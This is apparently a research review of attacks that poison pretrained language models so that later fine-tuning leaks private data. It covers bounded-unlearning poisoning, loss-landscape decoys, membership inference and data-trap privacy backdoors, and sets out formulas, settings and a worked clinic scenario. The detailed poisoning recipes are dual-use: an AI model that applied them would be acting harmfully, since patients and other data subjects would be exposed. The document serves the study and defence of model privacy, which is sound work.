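# Poisoned Pretrained Models and Privacy Leaks Through Machine Unlearning

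## The path from a downloaded model to a deletion request

A pretrained model, or base model, is a neural network already trained on a large body of general data that other people can download and adapt. Adapting one costs far less than training from scratch, so an organisation that wants a language model for its own documents usually starts from a download. If a person later asks the organisation to delete a record, erasing the file does not change a model that has already trained on it. Machine unlearning methods change the model so that it behaves as if chosen records had never been in its training data. Much of the demand for these methods comes from privacy law.

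Unlearning can also serve an attacker. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed experimentally that using unlearning to alter a base model before release can make the private data in a user's later training leak more easily. It is an open question whether a user's own unlearning, run months later to honour a deletion request, can make such a poisoned model leak everyone else's records. Researchers have demonstrated the parts of this attack separately, but a search of the literature found no experiment that combines them. The related-work section of *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known attacks that exploit unlearning by the harm they do: some activate a hidden backdoor, some use crafted deletion requests to cause errors, and some recover private data by comparing a model before and after the deletion. None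 of its examples starts from a poisoned base model and ends with a leak of the records that were not deleted. A related-work section is weak evidence that no such experiment exists, though this one covers exactly this family of attacks.

### A clinic and its model

Suppose a small clinic wants a language model that drafts visit notes in the style of its doctors. It finds a suitable base model on Hugging Face, a public platform where any registered user can upload one. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that the number of open models passed 2 million in 2025. The clinic trains the model further on its patient notes and makes it available through a web service. Later, a patient asks the clinic to delete her notes. If an attacker is involved from the start, the path looks like this.

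| Step | Who acts | What happens | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | Downloads an honest base model and alters its weights. **Unlearning can enter here.** | All the weights |
| 2 | Attacker | Uploads the poisoned base model | All the weights |
| 3 | Clinic | Downloads the model and trains it on patient notes | Nothing |
| 4 | Clinic | Opens the trained model to queries | Whatever the service returns |
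| 5 | Attacker | Queries the model about particular patients | Generated text, perhaps the loss as well |
| 6 | Patient | Asks the clinic to delete her notes | Nothing |
| 7 | Clinic | Removes the notes from the model. **Unlearning can enter here too.** | Nothing |
| 8 | Attacker | Queries the updated model and compares the answers with the old ones | Outputs from before and after the deletion |

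Steps 1 to 5 follow the attack of Rashid and colleagues. The later steps follow *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026), which studies a provider that answers deletion requests while outsiders keep querying its model. The attacker in that paper plays no part in the first two steps and has no influence over which records the provider deletes. The table combines the two attacks into one scenario, which nobody has yet tested as a whole.

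The attacker never needs access to the clinic's computers, because the clinic downloads the poisoned weights from a stranger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason to take poisoned weights seriously. It notes that earlier privacy attacks required the attacker to write into the victim's training data, which is hard to believe possible when an organisation trains on private, curated records.

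What the attacker can learn at steps 5 and 8 depends on the access the service gives. Access is black-box when an outsider can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box when the outsider also has the weights. Rashid and colleagues assume black-box access that returns both the generated text and the model's loss on any text the attacker submits. A service that returned only text would reveal less, because the attacker would have no losses to compare.

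The table lists unlearning twice, but the two uses have little in common. At step 1, the attacker uses it to cause a leak, running it on a base model that has not yet been trained on any patient notes. At step 7, the clinic runs it in good faith on the model it has trained, to unlearn notes that were in the training data.

### What training leaves in the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit the text that actually follows. For a text of T tokens it is

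L(θ; x) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the model's weights and the sum runs over the T positions. Dividing by T gives the average loss per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/16, its average loss is about 2.8 and its perplexity is 16, as though it were choosing blindly among sixteen tokens each time. Low perplexity on fresh text is the usual sign that a model works. Rashid and colleagues therefore use it to measure stealth as well as usefulness, because a poisoned model with ordinary perplexity gives its user no cause for suspicion.

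Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on the user's own data. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it might train one 4,096 by 8 matrix and one 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. Whichever method the clinic picks, training starts from the downloaded weights, and LoRA leaves them unchanged in the finished model.

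Training that lowers the loss on a note can lead a model to memorize it, meaning that the model can recall or regenerate its content. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to help with diagnosis. They then prompted each model with part of a record and looked for runs of 30 consecutive tokens that matched the original. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the match rate was 2.3% with 50-token prompts and 28.2% with 500-token prompts. The same model without the fine-tuning already reached 7.2% with 500-token prompts, so some of the matches are presumably stock phrasing. But 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned model also contained 3,192 items of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

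Stopping the training early would not have protected them. In a second model, already adapted to medicine, memorization rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A clinic that stops training when accuracy peaks therefore stops after memorization has already risen. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) also reports a substantial risk of leaking personal details, based on both synthetic and real data.

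The closest real counterpart to the clinic comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a current open model, for three passes on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices. They then tested what an outsider could extract from it, depending on what the outsider already knew. With only a patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children in the prompt, 4.8% of the generated note was verbatim from that patient's records. When the prompt contained the details in an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor and location), 95.9% of the outputs contained at least one verbatim passage, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes.

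These figures are near the high end of what one should expect, because the team kept names and dates in the notes and chose only patients with a sensitive diagnosis, and 36% of the memorized tokens in the appointment-reminder test were template text. But the base model had not been poisoned, so an attacker who poisons one is trying to increase a leak that already exists.

### What the patient's request asks for

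Suppose the clinic fine-tuned the model on 20,000 notes, 40 of which belong to the patient who requests deletion. Those 40 notes are the forget set, F, and the other 19,960 are the retained records, R. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines success by comparison with a model never trained on F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the comparison is between distributions of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the updated model has the same distribution as one trained on R alone. To achieve this, the clinic would go back to the weights it downloaded and repeat the fine-tuning without the 40 notes. It would not repeat the original pretraining, which it could neither afford nor reconstruct, so the second run would start with any alteration already present in the downloaded weights.

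Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained weights to imitate that second run at lower cost. The formal version fixes a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance. A popular choice requires, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean that no test could reliably tell the models apart. Yoon and colleagues complain that much work on language models claims the word "unlearning" without making any such comparison, and scores a method by whether the model stops giving certain answers. They have a point, and it bears on the clinic directly: a model that declines to discuss the patient may still carry the influence of her notes.

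The simplest method is gradient ascent, which Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought to language models. It is ordinary training with one sign reversed:

θ′ = θ + η ∇L(θ; F).

Here θ is the current set of weights, ∇L(θ; F) is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Training subtracts η∇L(θ; F) to make the text more probable, while ascent adds it, so each step makes the patient's notes less probable under the model. A few steps might raise the average loss per token on one of her notes from 1.2 (a perplexity of 3.3) to 4.0 (a perplexity of 55).

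The formula has no stopping point, so Jang and colleagues added their own. They counted a text as forgotten once the model was no better at predicting its tokens, or at completing it from partial prompts, than it was on average for text it had never trained on. This rule is sensible, but it checks only the model's outputs on the deleted text, so the rest of the model may not match a retrained one.

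The formula contains no term for R, so the trouble tends to appear in the rest of the model. *UNO* (2025) explains that when the gradients for the forget set and the retained records line up, a step that erases one also damages the other. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that aggressive, unconstrained ascent can wreck a model's general ability, and that ascent can raise the loss on the forget set while leaving the internal representations largely intact. An attacker at step 1 also risks wrecking the model, and few people would keep a base model that writes nonsense.

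### How to measure a leak

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can do harm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it was. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the most basic strategy is to guess "member" whenever the loss falls below some threshold.

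Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 notes, 500 that the clinic used (members) and 500 from similar patients elsewhere (non-members). Rashid and colleagues ran a test of this size, but the results here are invented. With a loose threshold, the attacker flags 400 members and 150 non-members, which gives a true-positive rate of 80% (400/500) and a false-positive rate of 30% (150/500). With a strict threshold, the attacker flags 40 members and 5 non-members, and the rates fall to 8% and 1%.

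The loose threshold looks better only in the laboratory, where half of all candidates are members by design. Among 10,000 notes of which the clinic used only 100, it would flag 80 correctly and 2,970 wrongly. The strict threshold would flag 8 correctly and 99 wrongly, so most of its flags would still be false positives. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a fixed and very low false-positive rate, often 0.1%. With 500 non-members, a 0.1% limit allows half a false positive, which in practice means none. A single non-member with an unusually low loss can then reduce the measured true-positive rate to near zero.

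The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. The 500 members and 500 non-members form 250,000 pairs, so if the member has the lower loss in 205,000 of them, the AUC is 82%. Guessing gives 50%. AUC also works for other yes-or-no questions, and Ronaghi and colleagues used it for diagnoses. When their simulated attacker tried to infer whether a patient had had an abortion, it reached an AUC of 91% using the details on an appointment reminder, compared with 51% using public facts alone.

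An attack can have a respectable AUC and still be useless. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss threshold on an image classifier and found that it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should have been surest. Some records, such as a routine note about a flu shot, will have a low loss whether or not the clinic trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that attacks therefore improve greatly when they set a separate threshold for each record. A low AUC can also be misleading. An attack that determines membership with certainty for one patient in a thousand and guesses on the rest has an AUC barely above 50%, but it still completely exposes that one patient.

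Data extraction is an attack that makes a model output text from its training data that the attacker did not already have. In the version that Rashid and colleagues use, the attacker knows the beginning of each record, by default the first fifth, and prompts the model to continue. The score is the number of records that the model completes with the text from the training data, so completing 25 of 500 records gives a score of 25, or 5%. This score treats all text alike, so a line of template about normal breathing could count as much as a diagnosis. It also leaves out the difficulty of telling genuine completions from plausible inventions, which a real attacker must do without the training data to check against. Membership inference can help with that, which is one reason the two attacks often appear together.

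Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a training run's output. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and the smaller it is, the less anyone who sees the trained model can infer about whether a particular record was in its training data.

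## How attackers use unlearning to poison a model before release

Data augmentation, a common way to keep a model from memorizing its training data, adds slightly damaged copies of each example so that the model learns what the copies share instead of one exact wording. Rashid and colleagues reasoned that if training on damaged copies reduces memorization, then training in reverse on them, before the user trains on the originals, should increase it. The team, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories and Pennsylvania State University, posted a preprint in August 2024 and published the final version at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025.

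The attacker uses gradient ascent, a method from unlearning research, but the noisy copies were never in the base model's training data, so there is nothing to remove. The victim fine-tunes the model and never unlearns anything. The experiments therefore show what an attacker can do with unlearning before release, but they don't test the effect of a later deletion request.

### Building the poisoned model

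The attacker begins with some knowledge of what the victim's data may contain. For membership inference, the attacker has a set of complete candidate records. The attacker does not know which of them the victim will train on, and treats them all alike. For data extraction, the attacker has only the opening words of each record.

Next, the attacker makes noisy copies. One method randomly inserts, deletes and swaps characters, changing 10% of them by default. Another inserts, deletes and replaces words, changing 30% of them by default, so "Patient reports chest pain after climbing stairs" might become "Patient reports chest window after stairs". For extraction, the attacker knows only the opening of each text, so they attach a false ending of 15 to 20 tokens. This ending is either a string of random words or a continuation that the unpoisoned base model generates from the opening.

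The attacker then runs gradient ascent on the noisy copies. Unlimited ascent would wreck the model, so Rashid and colleagues add a condition:

θ′ = θ₀ + η ∇L(θ₀; D′), subject to L(θ′; D*) ≤ c.

Here θ₀ stands for the unpoisoned base model's weights, η for the learning rate, D′ for the noisy copies, and D* for a sample of ordinary text. The first part is the same reversed training step that Jang and colleagues used to make a model forget. The second part keeps the loss on ordinary text at or below a limit c. (The paper's symbol for this limit is epsilon, but it is unrelated to the epsilon in differential privacy.) Rashid and colleagues call the combination bounded unlearning.

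The attacker can meet the condition simply by measuring the loss on D* after every small step and stopping before it passes c. If the honest model has an average loss of 2.5 per token on ordinary text (a perplexity of about 12.2) and the attacker sets c at 2.6, the ascent can continue until the perplexity reaches about 13.5. In the experiments, D* was 500 passages of Wikipedia text, the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and the attacker made at most five passes over the noisy copies. The victim's later full fine-tuning used a learning rate twenty times as high, so the poisoning probably changes the weights little compared with that fine-tuning.

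The attacker uploads the result. The victim downloads it, fine-tunes it in the normal way and opens it to queries.

### Three tests for membership

Once the service is running, the attacker submits each candidate record and measures the model's loss on it. Rashid and colleagues turn these losses into guesses in three ways.

The loss test guesses "member" if

L(θ_v; x) < t,

where θ_v stands for the victim's fine-tuned weights, x is the candidate and t is a threshold. Routine notes can fool this test, since their loss is low anyway.

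The reference-model test corrects for this. The attacker still has the honest base model, with weights θ₀, and can measure the same note's loss there. The guess is "member" if the loss has changed by enough:

|L(θ_v; x) − L(θ₀; x)| ≥ t.

If the model's loss on a flu-shot note is low at the start and still low at the end, the loss has changed little, so the note no longer looks like part of the training data.

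The reference-data test needs 500 extra texts that the attacker knows the victim will not use. Before release, the attacker runs the ascent on these texts as well as on the noisy copies. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the attacker measures its loss on the 500 texts to learn what losses to expect for records the victim did not train on. If a candidate's loss is lower than the losses of 495 of the 500 texts, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the attacker guesses "member".

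To extract text, Rashid and colleagues by default use beam search to continue each known opening. This method keeps the most probable partial texts at each step (here, five) and extends them all.

### How much more the poisoned models leaked

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and GPT-Neo 1.3B, a smaller model from the research group EleutherAI. In one set of experiments, the victim's data were 20,000 news article abstracts. In the other, the data were Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 records containing personal details such as addresses, phone numbers and passwords. The victim trained for up to five passes, with early stopping. The membership tests used 500 members and 500 non-members, and the extraction tests used 500 records from the training data.

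The table compares fine-tuning from an unpoisoned base model with fine-tuning from a poisoned one. The reconstruction results are for false endings written by a model, and the two membership columns show the result of the best test in each case.

| Model and fine-tuning | Data | Records reconstructed, of 500 | AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, full | News | 93 → 177 | 81.0% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 9.0% |
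| Llama-2-7B, full | Personal | 8 → 32 | 84.8% → 95.7% | 9.8% → 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, full | News | 79 → 120 | 80.7% → 86.4% | 2.8% → 5.4% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, full | Personal | 42 → 103 | 90.6% → 94.9% | 14.8% → 32.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | News | 6 → 18 | 74.6% → 81.1% | 0.2% → 3.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | Personal | 0 → 5 | 69.2% → 76.7% | 1.0% → 5.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, QLoRA | News | 5 → 17 | 74.7% → 80.1% | 1.0% → 3.4% |
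| Llama-2-7B, QLoRA | Personal | 0 → 0 | 69.0% → 75.8% | 1.0% → 5.0% |

With full fine-tuning, the poison nearly doubled the number of news abstracts that the attacker could reconstruct from Llama-2. The fourfold rise on personal records, from 8 to 32, somewhat overstates the poison's effect. The attacker recovered 8 records from the unpoisoned model when the beam search kept five partial texts, but 15 when it kept three. The most recovered from the poisoned model was 34, when the search kept seven. An attacker can try several settings, so the fairer comparison is 15 against 34, a little more than double.

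The fine-tuning method mattered more than the poison. A victim who fine-tuned the poisoned Llama-2 with LoRA exposed 18 news abstracts, while a victim who fully fine-tuned the honest model exposed 93. On personal records the figures were 5 and 8. LoRA protected less well against membership inference. On news, the attack reached an AUC of 81.1% against the poisoned model with LoRA, the same as against the honest model with full fine-tuning. So a clinic that uses LoRA makes it hard for an attacker to obtain the text of its notes, but an attacker who already has a note can still learn something about whether the clinic trained on it.

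The last column matters most to an attacker who needs to be sure. On personal data, with full fine-tuning of Llama-2, the attacker could identify 163 of the 500 members without a single false alarm, up from 49. On news, the number rose from 5 to 45. These numbers are fragile because the limit is so strict and there are only 500 non-members, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The comparison also slightly favors poisoning, since it sets the best of several poisoned variants against the best of two honest baselines. But the rates at 1% false positives, which allows five false alarms, also rose, from 8.2% to 24.0% on news and from 19.2% to 61.6% on personal data.

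No test was best in every case. On news, the reference-model test had the highest AUC, but it found at most 2 of the 500 members at the strictest limit, where the plain loss test found up to 45. On personal data, the reference-model test did best on both measures with full fine-tuning. With LoRA and QLoRA, it still had the highest AUC, but the reference-data test found more members at the strictest limit. An attacker would have to choose a test without seeing the victim's data, although trying the tests on similar text first would help.

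Rashid and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's membership scores were generally higher than GPT-Neo's because larger models memorize more. But size can't be the only factor, because GPT-Neo leaked more than three times as many personal records as Llama-2 when both were poisoned, and five times as many when neither was, even though it has less than a fifth as many weights.

They also tested a rival method by Wen and colleagues, which lowers the loss on the candidate records themselves before release. It reached an AUC of 76.6% on news with Llama-2, no better than the honest baselines.

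### Whether the poisoning is stealthy

Rashid and colleagues call the change in the fine-tuned model's perplexity negligible and conclude that the attack can escape any detection measure based on loss. Most of their figures support the first claim. With full fine-tuning on news, Llama-2's perplexity on held-out text was 16.00 when training started from the clean model and between 16.02 and 16.27 when it started from the poisoned ones. With LoRA on personal data, perplexity was 9.14 from the clean model and between 8.94 and 9.17 from the poisoned ones, so some of the poisoned models predicted the text slightly better.

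The exception is full fine-tuning of Llama-2 on the personal-data set, where perplexity rose from 9.15 to between 11.02 and 11.15. That increase of more than 20%, or about 0.19 in average loss per token, is large enough to matter in a comparison between two models. Rashid and colleagues also got the highest membership-inference AUC in the table in this setting, where the poisoning did the most visible damage. The GPT-Neo results partly answer this objection, since AUC on the same data reached 94.9% while perplexity hardly changed (19.68 to 19.75).

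A clinic probably wouldn't notice the poisoning from a perplexity of 11 alone, because that looks normal. To learn that 9.15 was possible, it would have to fine-tune an unpoisoned copy of the same model and compare the two. The poisoning is therefore easy to overlook for a user who makes no comparison, which is a weaker property than the one the paper claims.

The broader claim, about every detection measure based on loss, goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured perplexity and did not run a detector. The limit in the update covers only ordinary Wikipedia text, so the attacker can still raise the loss on anything that resembles the candidates. Ascent on a damaged copy of a note very likely raises the loss on the note itself, because the two share most of their words. A user who compared the starting loss on individual records with that of an honest model might see some of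 them stand out. The average loss would differ much less, because the 500 members in the news experiment made up only 2.5% of the training data.

### Why raised loss nearby makes the true record stand out

Rashid and colleagues use histograms of the loss to support the idea that an attacker can strengthen a model's memory of a record by making similar text less probable. When the victim fine-tunes an honest model, the loss falls on both members and non-members, because the records are similar and what the model learns from members also helps it predict non-members. When the victim fine-tunes a poisoned model, the loss on members falls further and the gap between members and non-members widens. They offer the comparison with data augmentation as an explanation but do not derive the effect.

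*Loss Landscape Poisoning*, a later paper by Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), explains the mechanism more clearly. The victim's ordinary training lowers the loss at the true record, while the attacker raises it at nearby alternatives, which are completions that fit the same context but contain the wrong value. Together they create a narrow pit in the loss with the true record at the bottom.

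A small calculation shows why the pit leads to a leak. The loss of a completion is the negative logarithm of its probability, so

P = exp(−loss),

where the loss is the total over the completion's tokens and not the average. Suppose that a clinic's data contain the sentence "Maria's file number is 4718", and consider the ten completions from 4710 to 4719. The losses below are invented.

| | Loss on 4718 | P(4718) | Loss on each of the other nine | P for each of the nine | P for all ten together |
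|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.3 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.84 |
| With the neighbours pushed up | 0.2 | 0.82 | 6.0 | 0.0025 | 0.84 |

After ordinary training, the model has learned roughly what Maria's number looks like but gives the true one only slightly more probability than the alternatives. An attacker who samples one answer gets 4718 a tenth of the time and has no good way to tell it from the rest. When the attacker raises the loss on the other nine completions, the ten together still have 84% of the probability, but nearly all of it is now on 4718, so a single query usually returns it.

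The upward push on the loss lowers the probability of the wrong numbers, and the victim's training on Maria's sentence shifts that probability to 4718. If her sentence were not in the training data, 4718 would be no more probable than its neighbours. The same mechanism can help membership inference, because the victim's training pushes the loss down only for members.

The attacker also doesn't need to know the secret to avoid pushing it up. For a nine-digit number, 100 random decoys have about a one in ten million chance of including the true value.

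The formula is most useful for short secrets. A 100-token note with an average loss of 1.2 per token has a total loss of 120 and a probability of about 10⁻⁵², but an attacker may still extract it if the true next token is the most probable one at every position. For long text, the attacker therefore benefits from any change that makes the true next token the most probable one more often.

Two side results in *Forget to Flourish* fit this account. Rashid and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as character noise increased to 30% and then weakened, which they attribute to the noisy copies no longer resembling the originals. They also found that fluent false endings written by the model itself, which resemble the true endings more than strings of random words do, worked better than random words (177 reconstructions against 124 on news with Llama-2).

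### Loss landscape poisoning as an attack

Al Mamun and colleagues turn the two forces into a single training objective:

L_total(θ) = Σ L(θ; y | x) − α Σ L(θ; s′ | x).

The first sum runs over the ordinary training data, which includes the secret, and y is the correct text after the prompt x. The second runs over the decoys s′, which follow the same prompt as the secret but carry wrong values. The number α sets how much weight the decoys get. Training minimizes L_total, so it lowers the loss on the ordinary data and, because of the minus sign, raises the loss on the decoys.

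This attacker acts during the victim's training, whereas Rashid's attacker finishes before the victim begins training. Al Mamun and colleagues consider three versions, which differ in what the attacker controls.

In direct model poisoning, the attacker can change the victim's loss function and add training samples, but cannot read the private data or see the finished weights. This attacker could apply the objective as written. However, an outsider seems unlikely to get this much control over a clinic's training without also being able to read the notes.

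In data poisoning, the attacker can only contribute training samples, which the victim trains on in the ordinary way. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the victim's loss function to perform gradient ascent, so the samples themselves must have that effect. For each decoy, the attacker uses a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's to search for a short string of tokens to place before the prompt. The attacker wants a string that makes ordinary training on the altered sample move the weights in nearly the same direction as gradient ascent on the original decoy would.

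The third version concerns federated learning, where several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages the results. The attacker is one of ten participants and targets another participant's secrets.

The tests used 100 invented secrets, such as Social Security and credit card numbers, with 100 decoys for each. In a demonstration on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, direct poisoning raised the probability of one secret from 0.07 to 0.92, reducing the loss from 2.66 to 0.08. The attack had the following effect across nine models with up to 13 billion weights.

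| Where the attacker acts | Secrets with P above 0.5, without the attack | Secrets with P above 0.5, with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's loss function and data | 0–1% | 99–100% |
| Training samples only | 0–1% | 54–100% |
| One of ten federated participants | 0–7% | 83–100% |

At a probability of 0.5, two samples recover the secret three times out of four. Most scores on standard reasoning tests changed little. These results, like those of Rashid and colleagues above, are for training without differential privacy. Both papers test training with differential privacy separately.

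In the data-poisoning version, the attack worked best with 100 decoys per secret. Using 50 left the target's probability at 0.09, and using 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack. Al Mamun and colleagues found that success depends on the ratio of the loss on the secret to the average loss on its neighbours. In successful attacks, this ratio was between 0.01 and 0.06. In the example of Maria's file number, it falls from 0.92 to 0.03.

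LoRA gave no protection in the *Loss Landscape Poisoning* tests, where all three Llama models used it and direct poisoning still exposed at least 99% of their secrets. With Rashid's attack, LoRA reduced the number of personal records reconstructed to 5 out of 500. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. For example, *Loss Landscape Poisoning* used 20 passes through the data rather than at most five, and targeted short secrets rather than whole records. The timing of the attack may matter too. An attacker who acts during training keeps raising the neighbours' loss for as long as the victim's training lowers the secret's loss. An attacker who acts before release raises the neighbours' loss only once, so the victim's fine-tuning can lower it again. The near-total extraction rates in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* are therefore weak evidence of how much a poisoned download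 would leak.

The size of the gradients may partly explain why ascent that ended before fine-tuning still has an effect at the end of it. When the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. If the ascent made a candidate record less probable, the record would have more influence on the first steps of fine-tuning than it would in an unpoisoned model. This would explain a faster fall in the loss, but the histograms show a lower final loss, which it does not explain. Neither paper derives that result, and the account of the two forces remains a good explanation of one attack and a plausible explanation of the other.

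### How much the attacker must already know

To carry out the membership attack, an attacker needs the full text of a candidate record before uploading the model. Most people outside the clinic do not have this text. The attack also cannot target notes that doctors write after the upload, since the attacker could not have made noisy copies of them. The remaining potential attackers already hold records and want to know where they ended up, such as a thief who wants to link a batch of stolen notes to a particular clinic or study.

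The extraction attack requires less, and it recovers more text when the attacker already knows more of it. When Rashid and colleagues gave the attacker the first 10% of each news abstract, the poisoned Llama-2 completed 95 of 500. With the first half, it completed 326. On personal records, the same change raised the number from 11 to 72. The unpoisoned model completed 93 abstracts when the attacker knew the first 20%, so the poison could be read as halving what the attacker needs to know.

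The openings in these tests came from records in the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them from somewhere. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, point out that someone without access to a private dataset does not have the openings of its records, and that common first words are too generic to lead to any particular text. Their own attack prompts the model with a topic instead. With 50 poisoned examples in the training data, it raised the share of training questions that came out almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba. Extraction can therefore work without known openings, but only if the attacker can write into the victim's training data, which an outsider could not do at the clinic.

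An attacker can guess the wording of a form more easily than that of prose. Al Mamun and colleagues use prompts like "SSN number for Alice is", which require only a name and a sense of how the form reads. Many clinical notes open with a name, a date of birth and a visit date, which anyone who has seen one of the patient's appointment reminders could write. The text after that opening may be harder to extract. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that attacks through altered weights struggle with random strings such as passwords and access keys, because nothing in the preceding words predicts them. They compared their attack with two other methods but not with the one by Rashid and colleagues. Still, Llama-2's low scores on personal records are consistent with their argument.

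*Forget to Flourish* reports results only for records that the attacker targeted before releasing the model. It does not measure whether the poison also exposes the victim's other records, which would be nearly all of a clinic's records.

### Whether the result holds on newer models

A search of later work found no replication of *Forget to Flourish* on its original models or newer ones. The evidence therefore comes from Llama-2 (2023) and GPT-Neo (2021), which few people would now choose as a starting point. Later papers mostly cite the result without running the attack. For example, *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as related work, but tests a different attack on the newer Qwen3 models and does not include this one in its comparisons. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* discusses the method of Wen and colleagues under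 privacy poisoning but leaves out the unlearning version.

In the survey's own tests, attacks that implant a backdoor by editing a few weights worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on modern open ones. Those attacks aim to control a model's outputs rather than leak its training data, so the finding may not carry over. Still, it shows that poisoning results from older models may not hold for newer ones. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* includes one newer model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, and supports the general idea that raised loss nearby sharpens memorization. It does not mention *Forget to Flourish* or test a poisoned download, so it is not a replication.

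Newer models may also leak more without any poison. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that after unpoisoned fine-tuning, an attacker with the right opening text could get Llama-3.2-1B to output 33.5% of the phone numbers that appeared once in the training data, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B to output 44.8%. The unpoisoned Llama-2 in Rashid's experiments leaked 1.6% of its personal records, though a phone number is much shorter than a whole record, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, if an unpoisoned model already leaks a third of such numbers, an attacker has less to gain from poisoning it.

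Better membership tests raise a similar doubt about the other baselines. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at positions where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong token, and check whether it gives the correct token more probability than the pretrained model did. On ordinary fine-tuned models, their test found 14.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier tests. Rashid and colleagues used simpler tests on their honest models, so their baselines probably understate what an attacker can learn without poisoning. The stronger test might also find more members in a poisoned model. Until someone runs it on both, we won't know how much poisoning helps an attacker who uses it.

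## Other ways to make a base model leak its fine-tuning data

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoned training data can expose other people's records. Adding eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, raised the true-positive rate of membership inference on a chosen image from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adding 64 poisoned sentences to a text corpus cut the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230. But an outsider can rarely add data to a clinic's records. In 2024 several teams instead poisoned the released weights, so that the model leaks more even when the victim trains it on clean data.

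Tramèr and colleagues also explained that this kind of poison has to increase the difference that the record's presence makes to the model. Adding copies of the record doesn't work, because the model then remembers it whether or not the victim's own data contain it, and the attacker learns nothing. Their simplest example is a classifier that labels an item by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours in the training data. The attacker plants neighbours whose votes tie, so the last vote decides the label. If the victim's data contain the record, it casts that vote. If not, another planted neighbour casts it the other way.

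### Weights that capture a training example

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, designed weights into which the victim's own training writes individual records. They call each such unit a data trap. It computes

h = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the input, w the unit's weights and b a number called the bias. If the output is zero, the training step leaves the unit alone. If an input x activates the unit, the step changes w by −ηg·x and b by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. An attacker who knows the starting values can divide the first change by the second and get x back exactly.

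Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5), the learning rate is 0.01 and g is 40 (invented numbers). The step lowers the two weights by 0.08 and 0.2, and the bias by 0.4. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.2, 0.5), which is the input.

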